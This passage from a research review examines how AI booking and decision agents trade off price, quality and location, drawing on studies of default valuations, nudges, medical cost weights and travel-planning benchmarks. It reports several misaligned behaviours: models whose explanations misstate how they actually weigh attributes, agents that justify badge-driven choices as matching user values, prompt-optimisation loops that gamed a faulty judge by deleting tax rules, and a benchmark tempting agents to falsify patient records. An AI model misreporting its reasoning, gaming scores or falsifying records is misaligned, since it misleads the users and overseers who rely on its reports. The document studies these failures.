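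The audit and *PriceBench* found different effects for chain hotels. In the audit, belonging to "a major international hotel chain" lowered a hotel's chance of being recommended by 1.8 points. In *PriceBench*, which used real names such as Hilton and Wyndham, many models favoured the chains. The models may have learned associations with those names in training that a generic description doesn't evoke. *PriceBench*'s chain hotels may also differ from independents in ways its controls missed.

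Each model also explained its recommendation. The attributes it mentioned most were broadly the ones that most affected its choice, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But the models hardly ever mentioned a hotel's place in the list, which did affect their choices, and one model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its explanations although brand made little difference. The explanations may therefore mislead users about how a model weighed the attributes, much as Yamin and colleagues found when models reported their own cost ratios.

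Two of the three authors work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also supplied the computing. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which limits how much the company's interests could have influenced the results.

### What past bookings and personas do

Most real agents know something about their user. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested how such information changes a model's willingness to pay. The room attributes, including the view, floor, club access and right to cancel, came from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. Three models each made 240 choices between two rooms, then repeated them with the order reversed. The study's logit model uses the price rather than its logarithm, so dividing an attribute's coefficient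 by the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay for that attribute as an amount of money.

The table below gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars with no information about the user, averaged over the two orders. The last column is from the human guests.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
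| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |
| Use of a smartphone | 1,273 | 377 | 159 | 164 |
| Larger free minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |

All three models valued the view at less than half of what the guests did, but valued club access and cancellation more. They would therefore book a room with a worse view and more extras than the guests would. The individual figures are uncertain, as Llama's value for the view was HK$511 in one order and HK$193 in the other. The guests answered in an earlier year and each had their own tastes, so Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale, not as the right answer.

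The researchers then told the models about the user's past choices. After three examples in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the estimate for club access rose to 6.4 times its original value for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and about ten times for Gemini. Three examples of cheaper choices generally lowered the estimates. A single example of a cheaper choice lowered them less reliably, and a deliberately clear one raised most of GPT-4o's estimates.

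Past choices contain less information than these jumps imply. If a user once picked D when B was the alternative, they will pay more than $137.50 a point, but the choice sets no upper limit. An agent learns little more from three such bookings, made from similar menus, than from one. They are far too little evidence to justify spending ten times as much on an extra.

Descriptions of the user (personas) had even stronger effects. When the persona was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always took the cheapest room, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of cases. In effect, they treated a wish to save money as a strict priority on price. Some students would want that, but many would pay a little extra to be able to cancel.

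The other persona was a business traveller whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The estimates for club access became HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. No two rooms in the study differed by more than HK$1,600, so these amounts can't be taken literally. They come from dividing by a price coefficient close to zero, which means that the models had almost stopped considering price. When the business persona was combined with three expensive past choices, Gemini's price coefficient changed sign, and the model favoured rooms for costing more.

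The instruction accounts for some of this, since it said that money was no obstacle. Baig and colleagues used milder personas and saw smaller shifts. The model valued the better rating at $98 a night when booking for a family on a budget and $153 when booking for a business traveller. It valued the environmental certificate at $37 for the family and $65 for a couple who cared about sustainability. A short description of the user moves the weights in a sensible direction, but how far they move depends on the wording and the model. Stating an exact cost in the prompt leaves the model less to interpret, though it still has to apply that cost correctly.

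### Prices for waiting and walking

Users often leave out location, and a model's default for it may be even less stable than its default for reviews. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (*Cash or Comfort?*, 2025) asked six models to act as a personal assistant and decide whether the user should accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting longer for an appointment or walking to another address. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and fitted a curve to the answers. The payment at which a model accepts half the time is its price for that inconvenience.

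The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The price of a five-kilometre walk ranged from €1.64 for Llama 3.3 70B (about €0.33 per kilometre) to €22.25 for GPT-4o (€4.45 per kilometre). Hotel E is seventy kilometres from the meeting and saves a dollar per kilometre compared with B. If these rates carried over to a journey by car or train, an agent using Llama would book E and one using GPT-4o would book B.

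The prices also changed with details that should hardly matter. Llama would have the user wait an hour for €0.96 in English but refused even €1,000 in Chinese. Mixtral 8x22B would do so for €7.95 in English but refused €1,000 in Dutch. Cedro and colleagues checked whether the higher prices followed the cost of living where people speak each language, but the pattern didn't fit. They also found a case in which one extra space in the prompt reversed Gemini's answer.

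Most of the six models rejected or undervalued payments that involved no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, in at least some scenarios. When the researchers asked why, the models often answered that the offer looked suspicious. People do this too, and the suspicion can be reasonable for a hotel, since a very low price may mean the hotel has a problem that the listing doesn't show. In *PriceBench*, GPT-5.4 Nano similarly preferred hotels in the second-cheapest tenth of prices slightly to those in the cheapest tenth, with measured quality held equal. A lower price sometimes counts against a hotel for such a model, and no positive weight on price can represent that.

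This study covers models from 2024 and early 2025 and has no human answers for comparison. Asking the models to reason first removed or reduced most of the refusals of free money, but it also lowered the prices they accepted for waiting. Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

### Order, wording and badges

These defaults depend on how the options are presented, so whoever controls the presentation can influence the booking. Economists use the word "nudge" for a change in presentation that shifts people's choices without changing the options or their prices. Several of these experiments include nudges for models.

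The simplest is the order of the list. In the audit by Baig and colleagues, being first was worth about $12 a night compared with the average of the other four places. That would rarely change a choice on the menu of A to D, where B leads by $33 at λ = 90. Most of the models were nearly neutral, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the first place raised the chance of a recommendation by about 26 percentage points, almost as much as the effect of the better rating across all the models. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk with any particular model. Shuffling the listings before they reach the model stops a site from buying the advantage, but a model that favours the first place will then favour a random hotel.

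A hotel can also change how much a model values a feature by rewording its description. When Reusens and colleagues cut breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of club access, the value each of the three models placed on it fell by about half. Some of this drop may be sensible, because a club with a free breakfast is worth more than one that might not have it. They also added a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, which any hotel could do for free. The value Gemini placed on the view almost doubled, and the value GPT-4o and Llama placed on it more than quadrupled. These increases are harder to justify by a difference in what the guest would get.

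All of these tests gave the model its options in a prompt, but Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, let four web agents click through copies of real websites for shopping, flights, restaurants, car hire, accommodation and housing. In some runs, the task instructions included a general value, such as frugality, or a specific preference, such as choosing vegan options. In others, they included neither.

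With no such guidance, the agents took the shortest route to finishing the task, and their choices leaned towards frugality and conformity. When the instructions included a value or preference, the agents used more of the sites' filters and their choices reflected that guidance. The frugality does not necessarily conflict with the high willingness to pay in *PriceBench*, because the two studies measure different things. An agent that takes the first acceptable cheap option may never open the better hotel, so it never faces the trade-off that *PriceBench* tests. In that case, it spends little because its search was short, not because it would pay little for quality.

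On six of the fourteen tasks, the researchers added badges for discounts, best sellers and popular choices. These often overrode the values in the instructions and shortened the agents' search. On the hotel menu, a "best seller" badge on D would work like the sponsor's bonus discussed earlier, except that adding it requires no access to the prompt. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also found that the agents justified such choices as consistent with the user's values, so a user who checks the agent's explanation might not learn that the badge determined the booking.

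## Whether agents follow an objective they are given

A developer who does not want a model's default preference can write an exchange rate into the prompt. The agent then has to search the hotels and use that rate to identify the best one. Models in the medical experiment by Yamin and colleagues were given weights to apply, but they had nothing to search for. In the travel tests by Qin and colleagues, agents had to search a large database without a stated exchange rate.

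### Stated costs in medical diagnosis

In the medical experiment, a model reads a short description of a patient and diagnoses an illness, rules it out or defers the decision. The cases cover heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All three models came out in 2025, and their developers have released newer ones since.

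Some of the prompts include the penalty for each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected penalties are as follows.

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the illness | (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm |
| Rule it out | p × cost of a missed illness |
| Defer | cost of deferring |

Suppose the penalty is 100 for a false alarm, 500 for a missed illness and 40 for a deferral. Ruling the illness out has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of illness is below 40/500, or 8%. Diagnosing it has the lowest when that probability is above 1 − 40/100, or 60%. Between the two, the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring doubles to 80, the model should defer only between 16% and 20%. These thresholds work like the switch points on the hotel menu.

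We can therefore infer the relative costs a model acts on from its decisions. If it starts diagnosing the illness at 30% instead of 60%, it is treating a deferral as 0.7 times as bad as a false alarm, although the prompt set the ratio at 0.4. We can infer only the ratios, because doubling all three costs leaves every threshold unchanged.

The analysis also needs the model's estimate of how likely each patient is to be ill. A model that often diagnoses illness may give little weight to false alarms, or may assign most patients a high probability of illness. Yamin and colleagues asked for this probability in a separate prompt. They then fitted a logit model like the one in *PriceBench*, with expected losses in place of price and review score.

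### How far the weights moved

They compared the cost ratios implied by each model's decisions before and after the prompt stated the costs. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so a model that moves from a ratio of 2 to 4 has covered half the distance to a target of 8. A model that covers between 80% and 120% of the distance counts as on target.

GPT-5 with high reasoning hit the target more often than the others and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and was the most likely to move the right way but stop short. DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. The models moved the wrong way more often on the ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms than on the ratio of deferrals to false alarms.

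To see how much these errors could matter, suppose a developer writes λ = 90 into the prompt for GPT-5.4 Nano, whose default in *PriceBench* was $500 a point. The table shows which hotel the model would book from the four-hotel menu, with λ in J set to the rate it ends up using.

| Share of the distance covered | Rate the model acts on | Booking | Regret at λ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25% (wrong way) | $768 | D | $38 |
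| 0% | $500 | D | $38 |
| 50% | $212 | D | $38 |
| 80% | $127 | B | $0 |
| 100% | $90 | B | $0 |
| 120% | $64 | B | $0 |
| 150% | $38 | A | $48 |

If the model moves only halfway, the agent still books D, so this user gains nothing. The model has to cover about 75% of the distance before the agent books B instead, and if it covers more than 134%, the agent books A. Other users need a smaller shift. GPT-5.4 had a default of $107, so for a user who values a point at $200, it would have to cover only 40% of the distance to switch from B to D.

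A model that misses the target could be consistently applying the wrong weights, or it could be deciding erratically. To tell these apart, Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the prompt should reduce each model's total losses, calculated using the stated weights and the patients' true conditions. Predictions that assumed the model had fully adopted the stated weights had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation was 0.91 for predictions based on the weights the model seemed to be using after the prompt. Part of that increase arises because this second set of weights comes from the same decisions that produced the reductions. Even so, the result suggests that much of the shortfall comes from models adopting the stated weights only partly.

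Single decisions were less consistent than the totals. When the prompt stated costs, 74–77% of a model's decisions matched the best choice under the costs inferred from those decisions, so about a quarter did not fit the model's own apparent weights. This may matter more to a traveller who makes one booking than to a hospital that sees thousands of patients and might care mostly about the total.

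### Changing one thing in the prompt and moving another

Some prompts gave the true probability of illness but stated no costs. If the weights in a model's objective had stayed fixed, correcting its beliefs should have helped most where those beliefs had done the most damage. But the gains predicted on that assumption had a weak negative correlation with the actual gains (−0.26). When Yamin and colleagues also allowed the weights to change, the correlation was 0.75. Models deferred less when they were given the probability, as though they now put more weight on avoiding deferral.

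The models' decisions also became much more consistent, with 90–99% fitting a single set of costs, compared with 61–82% under the plain prompt. Repeating a model's own earlier estimate back to it gave 85–100%, so it didn't matter much whether the probability was right. Seeing a number seems to have both changed the rule the models followed and helped them follow it.

Stating the costs of mistakes also changed some models' estimates of the probability that a patient is ill. It should not, because that probability does not depend on what a mistake would cost. When the researchers repeated the question without costs, the answers typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11. When they added costs, the answers typically differed from the original ones by 0.22 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.16 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the difference was 0.11, barely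 more than the ordinary variation.

This complicates the results on weights, because part of an apparent change in a model's costs could be a change in its beliefs. The main findings remained when the researchers used the other set of probabilities, though Llama's estimated ratios shifted noticeably. Random error in the probabilities had less effect. Noise that moved them by about 10% on average changed the typical estimated ratio under the plain prompt by at most 2.5%.

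A booking prompt could have similar side effects. A developer might add the number of reviews to each listing so that the model trusts small samples less, and find that the model will now pay more or less for an extra review point at every hotel. A model might also interpret the same mixed reviews more harshly after a developer adds to the prompt that the user cares a great deal about quality. Neither effect follows from the medical results, but a developer who checks only the intended change would miss both.

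### What models report about their weights

Asking the model which weights it uses would be convenient for a developer if its answers matched its decisions. Yamin and colleagues asked for the three costs in two ways, once for the illness in general and once with a particular patient's details. They then counted how many of the model's decisions were the best ones under the costs it had given, and how many were the best ones under the costs inferred from its decisions with the plain prompt.

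| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for a patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models usually reported a higher weight for a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Including the patient's details did not reliably make these reports more accurate, and it made DeepSeek R1's less accurate.

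The inferred costs appear to come from the same decisions that the table scores them on, which would give them an advantage over the reported costs. A fairer test would infer the costs from half the patients and score both sets on the other half. The inferred costs still did worse in the heart cases, where they matched only 49.5% of Llama's decisions, while the costs Llama reported for each patient matched 68%. This can happen because the fitting procedure picks the costs that make the decisions most probable overall, and those are not always the costs that match the most decisions.

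The wording of the question is also a problem. The model was asked what the relative costs "should be" in a decision support system. It could give a sincere and correct answer while following a different rule in its own decisions. The low percentages therefore show that the weights a model recommends are a poor guide to its decisions. They are weaker evidence that the model can't describe how it decides, because it wasn't asked to do that.

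A high score for the inferred costs can come from a habit of deferring as easily as from a careful weighing of costs. Under the plain prompt, some models deferred almost every time, and any costs that set a low enough penalty for deferring will match such a model's decisions. In the diabetes cases, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of the decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the costs it reported matched none.

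If a booking agent reports that a point is worth $90 but chooses as if it were worth $222, a developer who relies on the report will expect it to choose B, but it will choose D.

### How far diagnosis resembles booking

In both tasks, a model has to weigh one kind of loss against another at a stated rate. A model that only partly adopts the stated penalty for missed illnesses could plausibly do the same with the stated value of a review point.

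Some features of the medical tasks probably made them harder. To make a diagnosis, a model has to estimate a probability, whereas a booking agent can read a hotel's price and score on the listing. The prompt also required an answer of exactly two lines, so a model that did not reason beforehand had no room to work out the expected costs. GPT-5 went the wrong way half as often with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning. This fits the explanation, but it is only one comparison. A booking agent can usually write out its calculations or run them in a program.

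Models may also be more cautious about medicine than about hotels. Developers have good reasons to train a model to be cautious about diagnosing patients, and the frequent deferrals under the plain prompt look like that kind of caution. A stated cost then has to outweigh this caution to change what the model does. A model probably has no comparable reluctance to choose a hotel, although it does have a default rate for quality and may favour certain brands.

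Booking is harder in other ways. The medical task has three possible decisions and one uncertain quantity, while a hotel search can return dozens of options with ten attributes each. A booking agent also has to decide what to look for and when to stop searching, whereas the model in the medical task receives all its evidence at once.

### Searching for the best plan

*COMPASS*, a travel-planning benchmark by Qin and colleagues, tests whether agents follow an objective they are given. Its 281 tasks involve trips to 20 American national parks. In 142 tasks the agent has to find a hotel, in 69 a hotel and a flight, and in 70 a hotel, a flight and a park permit. Permits are often the hardest part, because their availability fixes the travel dates, which determine the flights and rooms the agent can book.

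The agent has 18 tools and a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. It talks to a user played by GPT-5, who may reveal the requirements gradually. For each task, the researchers wrote a program that lists every plan meeting the hard constraints and ranks them by the user's objective, so they know which plan is best.

Agents came near the best plan (within the top 5% or 10% of plans that meet the constraints) in only 20–60% of tasks. An agent that picked at random among the plans that meet the constraints would land in the top 10% about a tenth of the time, or somewhat more often if many plans tie. The agents were therefore optimising to some extent, though they often failed to get near the best plan.

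These percentages measure how often an agent misses, but give little indication of how much a miss costs the user. If 200 plans meet the constraints, the top 10% contains 20 of them. If the cheapest plan costs $900 and the twenty-first costs $910, an agent that books the twenty-first fails the test, and its user pays $10 more than necessary. If the twenty-first cost $1,200 instead, the same failure would cost the user $300. Measuring regret in dollars would distinguish these cases, and the benchmark has the data to calculate it for tasks about price.

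The models date from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3) to early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Most did fairly well when they only had to find a hotel and much worse when they had to coordinate several bookings. The open models' performance dropped the most. Newer models may well do better, so the causes of the gap are more informative than its size.

### Why agents stop short

Faulty tool calls were too rare to explain much of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 0.5% of its calls) or GPT-5 (about 1.5%). They could matter much more for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, where the rate was 12%.

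Qin and colleagues' main explanation for why agents miss near-optimal plans is that they search too little. As evidence, they counted each agent's distinct tool calls that worked and the distinct offers those calls returned. Stronger models made more calls, found more offers and reached near-optimal plans more often. But stronger models are also better at comparing the offers they find, so we can't tell from this correlation how much of their success came from searching more.

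Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct calls, and its success rate was lower on the tasks where it did. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model struggled to turn a large amount of information into a good decision. But those tasks may also have been the hardest, which would produce the same pattern.

When the same model could write and run Python code that called the tools, it often made more than 30 calls without its success rate dropping. Its overall share of plans in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%, or about 25 more tasks out of 281. That is well beyond the usual variation between runs, judging by an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose share had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point over five runs. With code, an agent can check every date in a month and sort the results, so it searches more widely and compares options more reliably. It isn't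 clear which of these caused the improvement.

The order of the searches matters as well as the number. A researcher playing the user asked two models for the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone in August 2025 and told them to explain their method. GPT-5 looked up the days of the week, concentrated on midweek departures because it expected lower fares, and sampled the beginning, middle and end of the month. Midweek trips were cheaper on average in the database. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates without giving a reason, then booked hotel nights that did not match the flights. One conversation with each model proves little about either, but the example shows how a few well-chosen searches can replace many.

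Agents also did worse when the user took more turns to state all the requirements. For example, a user who tells a booking agent the meeting's location in the fifth message may get a worse hotel than one who mentions it in the first, even though the final objective is the same. Some of the difficulty may come from the simulated user, since human reviewers found factual errors in 6.1% of its messages and wrongly revealed requirements in 4%.

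None of the models tested did significantly better when suspicious simulated users told the agent to double-check its recommendation without saying what might be wrong. If an agent has never opened the listing for B, reconsidering A, C and D will not lead it to B.

### Objectives without an exchange rate

In 154 of the tasks, the user wants the best value of a single quantity, such as the lowest price or the highest rating. This group includes requests like "the cheapest hotel with a score of at least 8", where the score is a hard constraint. In the other 127, the user lists optional features and wants as many as possible. No task requires the agent to give up some quality for a lower price at a stated rate, so the results can't show whether an agent would apply λ correctly.

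Counting features is a weighted sum with the same weight on every feature, and an agent could still get those weights wrong. Suppose the user's list contains breakfast, parking and a room that allows dogs. One hotel offers only breakfast, and another offers parking and allows dogs. The second hotel is better by two features to one, but an agent that gives breakfast three times the weight of each other feature will book the first. A low score on these tasks could therefore reflect poor weighting as well as poor searching, and because the weights never vary, readers can't separate the two from the score alone.

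### Telling a weighting error from a search error

The log of an agent's searches makes it possible to separate the two errors when J is known:

regret = [J(best hotel found) − J(best hotel available)] + [J(hotel booked) − J(best hotel found)]

The first bracket measures the loss from incomplete search, and the second measures the loss from choosing badly among the hotels found. Suppose λ is 90 and the agent opens A, C and D but books D. The best hotel it found was C at $285, and the best available was B at $252, so the search lost $33. Booking D at $290 instead of C lost another $5. Correcting the weights alone would save the user only $5, while a perfect search with the same faulty weights might save nothing, because the agent could still prefer D to B.

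A test can also remove the search step by putting every listing in the prompt. Any remaining regret comes from how the model applied the objective. Testing the model on the same listings both with and without search tools would show how much of the regret comes from search and how much from applying the objective.

Either version needs several values of λ. With only λ = 90, an agent that ignored the prompt and acted on GPT-5.4's default of $107 would book B and appear to follow its instructions perfectly. The table gives the regret, in dollars, of three hypothetical agents that each always book one particular hotel, regardless of λ.

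| Stated λ | Best hotel | Always books A | Always books B | Always books D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | A | $0 | $12 | $90 |
| $90 | B | $48 | $0 | $38 |
| $200 | D | $230 | $50 | $0 |

The agent that always books B has an average regret of about $21, the lowest of the three, even though it ignores the weight λ. A developer looking only at the average might prefer it to an agent that responds to λ but sometimes overshoots. To see whether an agent uses λ at all, the developer would also need to measure whether its booking changes at the right values of λ.

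## Balancing several goals over many steps

An agent that books trips all year can apply the same wrong rule every time, and its early bookings can change which options are available later.

Suppose an agent books 24 one-night stays a year in the same city, choosing each time from hotels A to D, and its developer scores it only on money saved compared with B's price of $180. It books A every time and saves $1,440. For a user who values a review point at $90, each of those nights has a regret of $48, which leaves the user $1,152 worse off over the year than with B. The developer measures only the savings, so the agent appears to have succeeded. If the agent keeps notes on what has worked and reads them before each booking, the notes will list A as the hotel to book. An agent with the right objective that booked A by accident on one trip in ten would cost the user only about $115 a year.

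Now suppose B lowers its price to $150 for guests who have already stayed six times that year. If the agent had booked B throughout, J would have been $222 on each of the last 18 trips, so the regret from always booking A rises to $1,692. Someone who checked the bookings one by one would find $48 of regret in each and miss the other $540, because the agent never stayed at B often enough to get the discount.

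A goal can also apply to a year of trips but not to any single trip. Suppose there is no discount, and the user has $4,000 a year for hotels and gains nothing by spending less. Staying at B throughout costs $4,320, so the agent should book A six times and B eighteen times, for $3,960. An agent scored on savings has no reason to stop booking A after six trips. To stop, it must keep a running total and change its choice of hotel when the total reaches the target.

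### Holding quantities near a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can balance several goals over many steps in very simple simulations. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps in each experiment. At every step, the model received the current quantities and the reward for its last action, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Earlier steps stayed in the conversation.

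Each prompt opened with "You are an agent living in a simulation", continued with text that depended on the task, and closed by asking the model to learn from its observations and "optimise for the best rewards".

| Task | What the model chose | Rule in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity with a target | How much to consume | No penalty for small deviations from the target | Both models mostly succeeded |
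| Two quantities with targets | How much to consume for each | The same, for each quantity | Both often pushed one quantity far above its target |
| Two quantities to accumulate | How to divide up to 10 units a step | Each further unit of a quantity earns less | Both often put everything into one quantity |
| A potato crop that regrows | How much to harvest | More potatoes left means more regrowth; avoid large variations | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

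In the tasks with targets, the quantities also changed at random, and the model could not lower them itself. If one was too high, the right response was to consume nothing and wait.

The models received correct feedback throughout. Pihlakas (2025) notes in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the rewards turned negative during the failures and the models carried on. In the accumulation task, the researchers also tried a second prompt with a sentence explaining that balancing the totals is beneficial. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the same experiments, that this hint helped considerably but some runs still failed.

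Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank models. Some runs went well to the end. Their published examples show when the failures began and how far they went.

| Run | Failure begins at step | State at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets of 100 | 42 | One quantity 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets of 100 | 67 | One quantity 131 above target |
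| GPT-4o mini, two targets of 100 | 8 | One quantity 10,978 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, accumulation without the hint | 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, accumulation with the hint | 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

In the run that ended 10,978 above target, the model at first took 5 or 10 units too many about every other step. From step 31 it kept raising the amount by 5, with a few interruptions, and by step 99 it was taking 325 units at a time. In the published steps the other quantity stayed within 10 of its target, so the model was still managing one goal while it ignored the upper limit on the other.

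In the accumulation runs, agents failed differently, by neglecting one goal altogether. If the value of each total grows with its logarithm, a common form of diminishing returns, then by step 100 one more unit of the quantity Claude 3.5 Haiku neglected was worth seven times as much as one more unit of the quantity it accumulated most.

Some faults were milder. In one potato run, GPT-4o mini began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation. Near the end, the crop grew back to its maximum even after a harvest of 4. Taking 4 every time would have yielded a third more food, with no variation in the harvest.

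### Maximising or repeating

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models behave like systems that maximise a single quantity without limit, although they seem to understand the task at first. One hypothesis is that the models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, because more reward is usually better in reinforcement learning. Another is that the models might learn to prefer extremes from being trained on a weighted sum of rewards, since putting everything into one term is often the best way to maximise such a sum. The second hypothesis could explain the accumulation runs, but it explains the overshoots less well, because each reward in those runs fell once its quantity was too high, however the rewards were combined.

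A third hypothesis is that the models continue the pattern of their own recent answers. This fits the published steps better, since the rotation of 2, 3 and 4 is such a pattern, and so is a series of amounts that rises by 5. A model trying to maximize one quantity had no reason to go up by 5. It could have requested a million units at once, because the prompt described the supply as unlimited and set no maximum. The task also makes repetition look like maximization. Because consumption can't be negative, a model that keeps answering "0, 5" will increase the second quantity whatever its goal.

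Repetition doesn't fully explain the failures, because the runs with a single target also lasted 100 steps and filled the conversation with the model's own answers, yet mostly went well. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract, apparently from a later revision, presents repetition as the leading hypothesis and calls it an open question why the failures are limited to tasks with several goals.

Loss of context is a weaker explanation, at least in its simplest form. The conversations were far from the models' length limits when the failures began. Pihlakas also points out that the latest state was enough to choose the best action, so forgetting the earlier steps should not have mattered. But the instructions came at the start of a growing conversation, and the experiments can't rule out that the models gave them less and less weight.

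The simplified format may have contributed, because the models replied with only numbers and wrote no reasoning first. A model that had to write "300 above target" before choosing might well have stopped. Larger and newer models might also do better. But the format also made the task easier in some ways, because a real agent has to find its running totals in a lot of other text and rarely gets a correct reward after each step.

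Pihlakas has proposed experiments that could separate these explanations. In one, the model sees only the latest state, so it has no pattern of earlier answers to repeat. If it still overshoots, repetition can't be the whole cause, although an abnormally high quantity might also prompt the model to keep going. Another experiment inserts a few excessive actions into the record of a run that was going well, to see whether the model continues them. Others repeat the instructions at intervals or erase the most recent steps after a failure. Pihlakas and colleagues report that models usually did not recover from failures by themselves.

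An agent that books hotel A six times to stay within its budget could fail in the same way. After those six trips, its record consists largely of bookings at A, but it has to do something different on the seventh.

### Loops that rewrite an agent's instructions

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the opposite problem, in which the models followed the score and the score was wrong. Wahi ran automatic loops to improve agents that review contracts and a similar loop for a model that rates code. One model rewrote an agent's prompt, the agent ran on test cases, and a second model, the judge, graded the answers against reference labels. The program kept a new prompt if the pass rate did not fall, and the next round started from that prompt.

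A faulty program had converted human reviewers' comments into labels. If a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even where the reviewer had described a violation. It therefore labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as a false alarm. To fix the supposed error, the loop removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

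The wrong label would have lowered the agent's score by only one mark in a single evaluation, but in the loop it changed how the agent would treat every later contract. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so matching one more label, even a wrong one, raised the pass rate by more than five percentage points. If no other case in the set concerned tax, removing the rules would not have lowered the score on the other cases. A booking agent's loop could lose its distance term in the same way if one record wrongly listed hotel E as next door to the meeting.

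Other rewrites raised the score without any wrong label. In the loop for rating code, one rewrite replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real answers had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the program selected the broken prompt. In a contract loop, a rewrite added words the judge tended to favour to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before.

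Wahi argues that a loop of this kind optimises towards errors in the score rather than averaging them out. The cases show how this happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens elsewhere, because they are one engineer's observations of one set of systems, with single runs and one family of models.

A loop that has to improve several things at once can also fail, even when its reference scores are sound. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) studied a judge that scores summaries from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. At each of 12 steps, one model compared the judge's scores with human ones, another turned the differences into advice, and a third rewrote the judge's instructions. They tested ten set-ups, which differed in how far they handled the four criteria together and in whether a check rejected rewrites that increased the error. In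 six of them, no rewrite beat the starting instruction, which only asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

When one model had to write advice covering all four criteria, the advice became vague. Another model rated how specific the advice was, and the average fell from 9.0 out of 10 for advice on one criterion to 3.7 for advice on all four. The rewriting model followed vague advice about as faithfully as specific advice. In one set-up without the check, the judge's rank correlation with the human scores dropped from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step, as one poor rewrite built on another.

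Good instructions could also interfere with one another when combined. When the researchers improved the judge separately for each criterion, the average correlation reached 0.305. Putting the best instruction for each criterion into a single prompt reduced it to 0.220, below the starting instruction's 0.284. A developer who tunes an agent's instructions on price, quality and location one at a time therefore can't assume that they will still work in a single prompt. These correlations are all low and come from one set of summaries, with three runs per set-up. Newer DeepSeek models improved more, but they too gained most from working on one criterion at a time.

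### Performance figures and the rules around them

Companies often judge an agent by a business figure such as profit. Pihlakas and colleagues cite *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which an agent runs a vending machine, orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and the agents rarely recovered. As in *BioBlue*, the failures had no clear connection with the model's context filling up. An agent that forgets its orders also loses money, so these runs provide little evidence of what a competent agent would give up for profit.

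*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a multi-step task, a set of ethical, legal or safety rules, and a performance target that is hard to reach without breaking them. In one scenario, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify records to meet the quota.

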